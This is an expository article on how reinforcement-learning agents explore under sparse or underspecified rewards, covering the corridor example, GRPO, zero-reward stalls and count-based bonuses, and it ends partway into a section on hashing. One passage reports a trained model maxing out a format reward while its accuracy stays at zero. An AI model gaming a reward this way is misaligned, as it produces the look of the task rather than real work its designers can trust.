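# How reinforcement-learning agents explore when rewards are weak or underspecified

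## What is exploration, and in what ways can a reward be weak?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an *environment*, such as a game, a simulated building, a robot's surroundings or a conversation. It receives a number called the *reward* and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Unlike a system trained by supervised learning, which is more common, the agent has no examples of correct answers to imitate.

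At each step the agent is in some *state*, meaning the facts about the environment that matter for what happens next, and it picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, and a *trajectory* is the record of the states, actions and rewards along the way. The *return* adds up the rewards of a trajectory:

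$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The *value* of a state under a policy, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s]$, is the average return for an agent that starts in that state and follows that policy.

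The agent learns only from data that its own behaviour produces, so it needs to explore. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, which may reduce its reward now. *Exploitation* means taking the action that has looked best so far. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that visits only a small part of its environment makes poor decisions because it knows too little, while one that keeps visiting unfamiliar parts gives up reward it could have had. In a test environment from *ReversedQ* (2026), for example, the agent can work on either of two combination locks, one worth a reward of 0.25 when it opens and the other worth 1. An agent that has mastered the first lock gives up 0.25 in every episode it spends on the second, where it earns nothing until it gets the whole combination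 right.

### The corridor

A single lock of this kind is enough to study most of the problem. The version used in the calculations below, the corridor, has these rules:

- There are 21 positions, numbered 0 to 20. Every episode starts at position 0, and the agent can see which position it occupies.
- At each of the positions 0 to 19 the agent chooses left or right. One of the two is correct and moves it to the next position. The other ends the episode and returns the agent to position 0, where the next episode begins.
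- A coin flip for each position, made once before training, settles which direction is correct there. The agent does not know the outcomes, and they never change.
- Reaching position 20 ends the episode and earns a reward of 1. Everything else earns 0. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$).

An episode therefore lasts between 1 and 20 choices, and its return is either 0 or 1. An agent that fails at its first choice gets the same reward as one that fails at its twentieth.

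Theorists call such tasks "chains" or "combination locks", and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces them back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons. The rules above are close to those in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017). In that paper's simplest variant, the same direction is correct everywhere, so an agent that kept repeating one action could get through by luck. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) removes this shortcut by assigning the correct actions at random and then keeping them fixed, as does the corridor.

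### Five kinds of weak reward

The corridor's reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero for almost everything the agent does. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) measures sparsity by reward density, the fraction of possible transitions that carry more than the usual reward. The corridor has 40 possible transitions, two from each of 20 positions, and only one carries a reward, so its reward density is 1/40. The paper sets no threshold below which a reward becomes sparse, and it argues that sparsity alone is a poor guide to difficulty. We can see this by changing the corridor so that a wrong choice merely leaves the agent where it is. The density is still 1/40, but an agent that flips a coin at every step now reaches the end after 40 choices on average.

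A *delayed* reward arrives long after the action that earned it. In the key-to-door task, a standard example, the agent must pick up a key early on so that it can later open a door with a reward behind it. Researchers often treat sparse and delayed rewards as the same thing, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a mistake. When rewards are delayed, actions may still affect them all the time, but only after a lag. In a heating system that takes an hour to warm a room, for example, nearly every setting affects the temperature an hour later. The agent must then work out which earlier action led to a reward, a problem called credit assignment. Most methods give more credit to recent actions, so they tend to reinforce the last steps before the door and neglect the key. The agent also has to explore to open the door for the first time, and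 until it does, there is no credit to assign. The effects of exploration and credit assignment are hard to separate in practice, and the survey acknowledges that experimenters often do so only by qualitative judgement.

The reward may also be *absent*. Suppose a robot explores an unfamiliar building overnight, before anyone has decided what it should fetch. No room gives it more reward than any other, but what it learns about the doors and stairs will determine how well it does in the morning. Researchers formalize this problem as reward-free exploration. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) aims to reduce the error in the agent's value estimates for every policy under every possible reward function, because any reward function might come next.

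A *noisy* reward varies even when the agent does the same thing in the same state. For example, if one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and another does so with probability 0.5, there is about a one-in-four chance that the worse lever will be ahead after ten pulls of each. An agent that commits to one lever at that point will often choose the wrong one, and it will never discover the mistake because it has stopped pulling the other.

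Finally, a reward is *underspecified* when several different behaviours earn it equally but the designer wanted only some of them. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that answers questions by writing small database programs. The question is which nation won the most silver medals, the table lists medal counts, and the reward is 1 if the program returns "USA". A program that looks for the most silver medals returns "USA", but so do programs that look for the most gold medals or pick the top-ranked nation. All three earn 1, though the last two could fail on a table where another country led in silver. The reward is also sparse, because few of the possible programs return the right name.

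Sparse, delayed, absent and noisy rewards all leave the agent with too little information. The designer may know which behaviour is best, and the reward, once there is one, may even rank behaviours correctly, but the agent has not received enough of it or cannot tell which actions earned it. More attempts help, and so does better use of them. With an underspecified reward, the agent may have all the information there is. It could run every possible program on the medal table, learn exactly which ones earn 1, and still have no reason to prefer the one that counts silver. The designer lacks control over the outcome because something other than the reward will determine which of the winning behaviours the agent adopts. The survey of credit assignment defines the *null space* of a policy as all the policies that have the same value as it in every state. A reward is underspecified when the null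 space of the best policy also contains policies that the designer would reject. Exploration can find more policies in that set, but it can't determine which of them the designer meant.

### Undirected and directed exploration

Amin and colleagues start from Sebastian Thrun's 1992 distinction between two ways an agent can choose which unknown actions to try. *Undirected* exploration relies on random variation, regardless of what the agent has or hasn't learned. *Directed* exploration uses a record of past experience to seek out what is still unknown.

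*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* gives an example of how an agent can use a record of its uncertainty. The agent must choose between two actions. It estimates the value of action 1 at 0 and that of action 2 at 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the standard deviation for action 1 rises to 5, so that the agent hardly knows what the action is worth, and the other numbers stay the same. Three common rules respond to this change as follows.

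- Under *ε-greedy* choice, the agent takes the best-looking action except for a small fraction ε of the time, when it picks at random. Only the estimates 0 and 2 enter into this, so nothing changes.
- *Boltzmann* choice makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. Action 1 gets about 12% in both cases.
- *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible value for each action from the agent's current beliefs and takes the higher. Action 1 gets about 8% in the first case and 35% in the second.

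Only Thompson sampling, a directed method, takes the agent's uncertainty into account. The probabilities in Boltzmann choice don't measure that uncertainty, because they depend only on the agent's estimates.

According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the effort needed for directed exploration can grow polynomially with the number of states, while for undirected exploration it generally grows exponentially. The polynomial result comes from methods designed for environments with a manageable number of distinct states. It does not carry over easily to an agent that sees camera images or game screens and rarely sees exactly the same one twice.

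One way to direct an agent is to change what it is rewarded for. The *extrinsic reward* is the reward for the task, set by the designer. An *intrinsic reward* is one that a program computes from the agent's own experience, such as a novelty bonus, which is larger for states the agent has met less often. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the usual way to combine the two, a weighted sum:

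$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{int}} + \beta\, r_{\text{ext}}$$

The agent pursues only the task when $\alpha = 0$ and explores without a task when $\beta = 0$.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" can mislead. Aubret and colleagues point out that hunger comes from inside an animal but counts as extrinsic because the motive is the food. Intrinsic rewards differ from extrinsic ones in that they depend on the agent's history. Position 12 of the corridor earns the same extrinsic reward on the first visit as on the thousandth, while a novelty bonus for it shrinks with each visit, so the agent's learning target changes as it learns. Directed exploration does not require an intrinsic reward. Thompson sampling, for example, directs the agent using its uncertainty about the extrinsic reward, without changing that reward.

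### Language models as agents

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement Learning* maps this process onto the scheme above: the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, and the finished answer is the trajectory. The reward is zero at every token before the last. At the last token, a *verifier*, which is a program or model that checks the output, assigns the reward. For a mathematics problem, the verifier might compare the final answer with a known solution and give 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

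A model writing a 20-token answer, with two options for each token and only one sequence that the verifier accepts, faces a problem much like the corridor. The model's position is worse because a wrong choice in the corridor ends the episode at once, so the agent can see where it went wrong. The model writes all 20 tokens before receiving a single 0, which doesn't show where the mistake was.

A language model has already learned from a great deal of text, so when it samples tokens at random, the results are mostly plausible attempts. This exploration is still undirected, but it starts from a much better point than purely random choice. Designers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model, which guards against overfitting to the reward and also keeps the search near that model's behaviour. *LAD* (2026) reports that most work on training language models has gone into better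 exploitation, and that a growing body of research attributes limited results to insufficient exploration.

To learn from a reward, the model needs something to compare it with. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the value of each state. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, 64 of them in that work, and each answer competes with the rest of its group. Its *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

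$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, while $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. Every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a group of eight answers and a verifier that gives 0 or 1, the formula yields:

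| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a rare success a strong push, and the rarer the success, the stronger the push. A lone correct answer among 64 would have an advantage of 7.9. This seems useful when a model has stumbled on something new, but the division also has drawbacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and *Reinforcement Learning* adds that dividing by such a small standard deviation can make training unstable. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which cuts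 the advantage of a lone success among eight from 2.65 to 0.875.

If all eight answers fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, however different the attempts were. (The standard deviation is also zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions the small constant that prevents division by zero.) Similarly, two answers that pass the verifier receive the same advantage, even if one rests on a sound argument and the other on a lucky guess.

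## What does an agent do when it almost never sees a reward?

An agent whose every attempt has failed has no rewards to learn from and can only keep trying things. Most agents rely on random variation at this stage, usually produced in one of these ways:

- *ε-greedy* choice, which picks at random a fraction ε of the time. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the better-looking one 95% of the time, since half of its random picks land on it too.
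- *Softmax* sampling, another name for Boltzmann choice. A setting called the temperature controls how random it is: the agent divides each estimated value by the temperature before taking the exponential. At temperatures near zero, it almost always takes the best-looking action. At high temperatures it treats all actions nearly alike. Language models sample tokens in the same way, from scores that the network assigns to them.
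- A *policy-entropy bonus*: the designer adds a multiple of the policy entropy, $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, to the quantity that training maximizes. With two actions, $H$ is 0 if the agent always makes the same choice and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, if it flips a fair coin. The bonus therefore discourages the agent from becoming predictable.

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) attributes the popularity of methods such as ε-greedy to their generality. They assume little about the environment and are easy to implement, while many cleverer methods do worse outside the few games that inspired them. ε-greedy also never rules out a solution completely, because it gives every possible sequence of actions some chance of occurring, though that chance can be extremely small.

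### Twenty coin flips

In the corridor, the three methods start out identical. Every reward before the first success is 0, so an agent that begins with equal estimates for left and right has no reason to change them. ε-greedy choice must then break ties at random, softmax sampling gives both directions the same probability, and the entropy is already at its maximum. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) describes the same situation in a similar chain of states. The agent flips a coin at each position, and its chance of getting through in a given episode is

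$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

The first reward therefore takes about a million episodes on average. Most episodes are very short, and the mean length is two choices. The agent reaches position 10 once in 1,024 episodes, and the second half of the corridor multiplies the wait by another 1,024. With 50 positions, the average wait would be about 1.1 quadrillion episodes.

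An agent that kept a record of its failures, as count-based methods do, would get through the corridor after at most 20 of them, because each failure reveals one wrong choice. A randomly exploring agent ignores this information. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) points out that such agents keep trying actions they have good reason to avoid. After a thousand failures at position 0, the agent still goes the wrong way half the time, because the right way has also produced no reward.

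Random choices also tend to cancel each other out. Dabney and colleagues simulated an agent in an open grid whose preferred policy was to walk straight down from the top. Even when half its steps were exploratory, it almost never left a narrow band around that path. They propose repeating each exploratory action for a random number of steps, which takes the agent farther. This works well where one direction leads somewhere new, but it would not help in the corridor, where a separate coin flip determined each correct direction.

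A learning agent can do worse than one that acts at random. Weng and Li (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents up to 5,000 episodes to solve chains of different lengths. A uniformly random agent managed a length of 11, while an ε-greedy agent with a neural network managed only 8. This is probably because a new network's estimates are unequal, which gives the agent arbitrary preferences before it has seen any reward. The agent also acted on these preferences more often as ε fell from 0.9 towards 0.05 during training.

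### The zero-reward barrier

Until the agent receives a reward, it has nothing to learn from, so it doesn't get better at searching as it goes. An agent that estimates values moves each estimate towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the next state. If both are zero, an estimate that starts at zero stays there. Likewise, if every answer in a GRPO group fails, the reward produces no update.

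If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

This is the probability that at least one of $G$ independent attempts at that question succeeds, which is the model's *pass@k* for $k = G$. With $p = 0.001$ and groups of 8, it is about 0.8%, or one group in 125.

| Success rate per answer | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
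|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

Larger groups don't solve the problem. At the lowest success rates, a group of 64 is about eight times as likely to contain a success as a group of 8, but it takes eight times as much compute to generate.

Groups without a success are common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 mathematics training problems, or about 15%. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion parameters 32 attempts at each problem in a harder collection, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. Some of these problems may still be solvable, since a model with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. But when *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) applied GRPO to problems that a model had failed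 in all 64 attempts, training brought little or no improvement.

### The star-graph experiment

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested whether a better algorithm could get a model past this barrier. Their puzzle is a star graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model receives a list of connections and must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches with paths of ten nodes each. The reward is 1 for the exact path and 0 otherwise. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 1.5 billion parameters and wrote five answers per question.

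They compared four training methods:

- Dr. GRPO, the variant without division by the standard deviation, served as the plain method.
- VinePPO improves credit assignment. The model completes its answer several times from just before and just after each reasoning step, and the step earns credit for any change in the success rate.
- Rewarding Progress supplies dense rewards, meaning rewards for intermediate steps. It works much like VinePPO, except that a separate policy, called the prover, writes the completions.
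- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning encourages diversity by training the model to succeed at least once in N attempts.

All four methods had a success rate of zero on the hard graphs, even though the researchers gave the two slower ones about five times as long. All four learned the task on Degree-3-Path-3 graphs, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, so faulty implementations are unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs.

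The step-by-step methods failed because they need some completions to succeed. If every completion fails both before and after a step, the difference in success rate is zero, and the dense reward gives no more signal than the original one. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried provers that could already solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. At least half of the steps now produced a signal, but the model's answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words, and its success rate stayed at zero. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model in training. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also ended in repetition, even on medium-sized graphs that plain Dr. GRPO could learn. When almost every answer fails, this method puts large weights on the failures, which pushes the model away from its own answers without giving it a better one to move towards.

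Changing the training data worked where changing the algorithm had not. When Degree-5-Path-5 graphs made up half of the training set, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs. Other easy graphs were no use:

- With Degree-2-Path-5 graphs, the model often checked two branches and then committed to an answer. That is enough when there are only two branches, but not when there are ten.
- With Degree-5-Path-2 graphs, the endpoint sits right next to the centre. The model learned to look it up in the list and never learned to follow a branch and turn back.

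In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the data. A mixture of all four kinds of graph succeeded, so a designer need not know in advance which easy tasks will help. The 65% prover is further evidence that the skill carries over, since it had trained only on Degree-5-Path-5 graphs. But the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the remedy requires some tasks that the model can already solve occasionally.

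### What stalled agents do instead

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was so hard that the model got every answer in every group wrong. On a dashboard, this looked the same as a slow start. The model began to learn when it was given an easier task first, with harder ones to follow. Verma now checks before training that some groups contain both successes and failures, and decides in advance when to give up.

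A high share of zero-reward steps doesn't by itself show that training has stalled. In another of Verma's runs, a 32-billion-parameter model received no reward on about 70% of its steps, and the team drafted an order to stop the run. But the model was learning from the mixed steps, where the mean reward was 0.48.

A stalled model can still change when the advantages are zero if its training objective includes other terms, such as an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model. Verma warns that these terms can keep the loss changing while the model learns nothing about the task.

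Agents may also learn to collect an easier reward without solving the task. Designers sometimes add a small reward for presenting an answer in the right format, hoping to get training started. Verma describes how the format reward can climb to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero, and so rewards format only when the answer is correct. The agent can then no longer earn reward for format alone, but a model that never answers correctly again receives only zeros, so it still needs an easier task.

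In an example from Osband and colleagues, a chest at the far corner of a grid holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. Each step towards it carries a tiny penalty, adding up to 0.01 for the whole trip. An agent that maximizes its expected reward in the current episode stays away, because the chest is worth 0 on average and the trip would bring its expected reward to −0.01. It makes the same calculation in every later episode, so it never learns whether the chest holds the treasure, which would give it a net reward of 0.99.

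### Why easier tasks can work where more randomness fails

The random agent in the corridor is already as random as it can be. A language model can be made more random, but this can make it less likely to complete long solutions. If a solution takes 100 correct choices and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in about 0.6% of attempts. If extra randomness lowers its accuracy on each choice to 90%, the success rate falls to about 0.003%. More randomness could help a model that is confidently wrong at one crucial point, but it also affects every other choice.

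Qu and colleagues tested an entropy bonus on problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. The share of solvable problems was about the same as with plain training, while the randomness of the model's token choices grew out of control. They also relaxed the limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability, so that the model could learn more from rare successes. This also increased randomness, but the model didn't solve meaningfully more problems.

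Easier tasks shorten the search. Suppose the designer starts the corridor agent at position 15, so that it needs only five correct choices, which take 32 episodes on average to find. Once it has learned these, it can start at position 10 and learn the next five, and so on back to the beginning. The four stages take about 128 episodes in total, assuming the agent learns from a single success and then repeats what it has learned without error. In one long search, every five extra positions would multiply the number of episodes by 32 instead of adding 32.

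In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that the time a simplified language model needs to learn a task can depend on how far from the answer its training examples start. The model sees two chains of $n$ nodes and must find the end of the one it starts on. If enough training examples start close to the end, the learning time grows polynomially with $n$, but if all of them start far away, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially. Reward is common in this task, because a model that wanders between the chains ends up at the correct end about half the time. But over a long walk, the result depends so little on any one step that good steps lead to hardly more reward than bad ones.

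The same researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. Training only on the hardest puzzles gave 52.9% accuracy on new puzzles of that difficulty, compared with 96.2% for a mixture of all difficulties. A mixture that left out the hardest third still gave 91.6%.

Qu and colleagues found the opposite with ordinary mathematics problems. Adding easier problems sped up early progress on the hard set, but the model then levelled off below what it achieved by training on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards, at the expense of the rest. In a test with two problems, an unrelated easy problem greatly delayed learning of the hard one, while a closely related one interfered less. The findings probably differ because of how much the tasks have in common. A method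 for searching five branches also works for ten, but solving one mathematics problem may not help much with another.

Demonstrations can help when no suitable easy task exists. Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human-written solution, using the shortest opening from which it could succeed at least once. This resembles starting the corridor agent partway along. They trained on equal numbers of problems with and without openings. When tested without help, the model solved about 10% more of the hard problems than it did with standard training. The method seems to work partly because the model restates and revises the opening, which gives it practice at the earlier steps. When the researchers told it not to repeat the opening, it solved more problems with openings but did worse without them.

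Training the model to copy the human solutions in full worked less well. After many passes over the solutions, the model had memorized them and lost the variation it needed to explore, while after fewer passes it could not write reliably in either its own style or the human one. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between the two styles by mixing the model's own reasoning into the expert solutions before reinforcement learning begins.

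## How do count-based novelty bonuses work?

Count-based methods record how often the agent has tried each action or visited each state, and turn the record into a novelty bonus. The simplest setting for them is a *bandit*, a task with one state and several levers, each with its own unknown average reward. (A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine.)

### Counting pulls of a lever

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". It applies to rewards between 0 and 1. The agent pulls every lever once, and after that it always chooses the lever $j$ with the highest value of

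$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_j}}$$

- $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward from lever $j$ so far. An agent that only exploited would look at nothing else.
- $n_j$ is the number of times the agent has pulled lever $j$. The more pulls, the smaller the bonus.
- $t$ is the total number of pulls of all levers. Its logarithm grows slowly but without limit, so the bonus of a neglected lever creeps up until the agent tries it again.

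The bonus is a margin of error. After $n$ pulls of a lever, the probability that its average reward falls short of its true mean by more than $c$ is at most $e^{-2nc^2}$. Setting $c$ to the bonus makes this limit $t^{-4}$, or one in 100 million after 100 total pulls, so the average plus the bonus is almost certainly no lower than the true mean. Researchers call this approach *optimism in the face of uncertainty*: the agent treats each lever as if it were as good as the evidence allows. Pulling a lever shrinks its bonus, so if its rewards are low, the agent moves on.

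The two levers from earlier give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose the agent has pulled the first 90 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and the second 10 times, with an average of 0.5. Adding the bonuses of 0.32 and 0.96 gives totals of 0.92 and 1.46, so the agent pulls the second lever next. On average, that pull yields 0.1 less than pulling the first lever would. But the agent can't tell which lever is better, and the same calculation would bring it back to the better lever after an unlucky start.

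Auer and his co-authors proved that the expected number of pulls of a worse lever is at most $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ plus a small constant, where $n$ is the total number of pulls and $\Delta$ is the gap between that lever's mean and the best one. With a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 11,000 pulls in the first million. An ε-greedy agent with ε fixed at 0.1 pulls the worse lever about 50,000 times in every million, however long it runs.

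The advantage was smaller in practice. In experiments by Auer and colleagues, an ε-greedy rule with a shrinking ε nearly always performed best when tuned to the task, but its performance dropped quickly when it was poorly tuned. A refined version of UCB1 came close to the well-tuned rule in most cases without task-specific tuning.

### Planning towards untried actions

In a task with many states, an action's value depends partly on where it leads, which a count at the agent's current position doesn't measure. Suppose the corridor agent always took the direction it had tried less often at its current position. The two counts at each position would stay nearly equal, so the agent would choose the wrong direction on half of its visits to every position. It would need about 524,000 episodes on average to reach the end, half as many as it would need if it chose directions at random.

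*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gets around this by having the agent plan. The agent keeps a model of its environment, a table of where each action leads and what reward it gives. Every entry starts out as "unknown", and the agent assumes that an unknown entry gives the highest possible reward. It follows the best plan under this model. Once it has tried an action often enough, it replaces the assumption with what it observed and plans again.

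Such an agent never has to decide whether to explore or exploit. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that its plan is always either close to optimal or likely to reach an unknown entry soon. Because the number of entries is limited, the agent behaves nearly optimally after a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the environment. It must recognize every state it enters and know the maximum reward in advance, though Brafman and Tennenholtz thought the second requirement could be removed.

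In the corridor, a single try shows the agent what an action does, and the highest possible return is 1, so the agent values every untried choice at 1. Suppose it reaches position 7, goes left and fails. Going left from position 7 is now worth 0, but going right is still worth 1. Planning backwards from there, the agent also values the known path from position 0 to position 7 at 1. In the next episode, it can go directly to position 7 and then go right.

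The agent therefore fails at most 20 times and reaches the reward by the 21st episode. If it moves on whenever it has found the correct direction, half of its first guesses will be right and it will need 11 episodes on average. The worst case takes 230 choices. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) gives a general limit for R-max in worlds without randomness. That limit is the number of states times the number of actions times the length of an episode, or 800 choices here.

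These figures assume that the agent knows the corridor always behaves the same way. If it needed ten tries of an action before relying on its model of that action, it could fail 200 times before its first success, which is still far fewer than a million.

### Why the bonus should fade

R-max treats an action as completely unknown until it has enough tries, and as completely known from then on. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, studied a more gradual method called MBIE-EB, where EB stands for "exploration bonus". The agent estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ by solving

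$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

The first term is the average reward the agent has received for this action in this state. The second is its estimate of the value of what follows, where $\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the share of tries that led to state $s'$. In the bonus, $N(s,a)$ is the number of tries and $\beta$ is a constant the designer sets. An untried action starts at the highest possible value. Each state's value feeds into the values of the states that lead to it. As *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) explains, this spreads bonuses backwards through the model and draws the agent towards unfamiliar states several steps away.

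The bonus shrinks with the square root of the count $N$ because the error of an average does too, so four times as many tries halve both. A bonus that shrank more slowly would keep the agent exploring long after its estimates were good enough, while one that shrank faster could make it give up on a good action after some bad luck. For example, if an action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, its average after 100 tries is typically off by 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the square-root bonus is then 0.1, which covers the error, but a bonus of $\beta/N$ would be 0.01. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng that no method whose bonus is at most $\beta/N$ can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in polynomial time.

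Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, MBIE-EB acts within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value on all but roughly

$$\frac{|S|^2 |A|}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With 20 states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about $8 \times 10^{17}$ steps. As a forecast of learning time in a small world the bound is useless. Its significance is that it grows only polynomially with the number of states.

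The best bound for R-max is about the same as the one for MBIE-EB, but Strehl and Littman argue that a gradual bonus has a practical advantage. In a bandit, R-max has to pull every lever a fixed number of times before it uses any of the data, while MBIE-EB can abandon a clearly inferior lever early.

### When no state comes up twice

Count-based bonuses work only when states recur. Game screens rarely do, so almost every new screen has a count of zero. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that all unvisited states then get the same bonus, so the agent can't use it to choose which of them to head for.

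Bellemare and colleagues proposed a *pseudo-count*, which can be above zero for a state that the agent has never met but that resembles ones it has. They start from a density model, a program that learns from the states seen so far and assigns a probability to any state. Call the probability it assigns to a state $\rho$. Now train the model on that same state once more, and call the new, usually higher probability $\rho'$. If the model were simply counting, with $N$ sightings of this state among $n$ observations, the two probabilities would be

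$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

For any other density model, $\rho$ and $\rho'$ can be measured, and $N$ and $n$ are the unknowns. The first equation gives $n = N/\rho$. Putting this into the second and solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

We can check the formula with a state that the agent has seen once in 100 observations. A counting model assigns it probability $\rho = 1/100$, which becomes $\rho' = 2/101$ after one more sighting. The numerator is $\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{99}{101} = \frac{99}{10{,}100}$. The denominator is $\frac{2}{101} - \frac{1}{100}$, which is also $\frac{99}{10{,}100}$, so $N = 1$, which matches the actual count.

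The formula does not require the state to have occurred before. A new screen also gets a pseudo-count of 1 if it looks enough like earlier ones for the model to produce the same two probabilities. The less the model changes, the higher the pseudo-count. If $\rho$ had risen only from 0.01 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count would be about 99, because such a small change implies that the model has already been trained on many similar states.

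The formula fails if $\rho'$ is lower than $\rho$, because the count is then negative. Simple density models can rule this out, but neural networks sometimes overshoot during training. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) switched to a neural density model and treated any such drop as no change, which makes the pseudo-count infinite and the bonus zero.

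Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up the screen for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, and always stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. But both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, which were about 1,285 for the far side and 140,000 for the starting position, and the ratio between them was also wrong. Pseudo-counts are therefore unreliable as numbers of visits, but they do measure relative familiarity, which is what a bonus needs.

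### Hashing, features and coin flips

A simpler way to get repeated states is to sort states into bins and count the visits to each bin. *#Exploration* (2016) does this with SimHash. The program describes each state by a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a fixed random matrix with $k$ rows, and keeps only the signs of the $k$ results. States with the same sequence of signs share a count.

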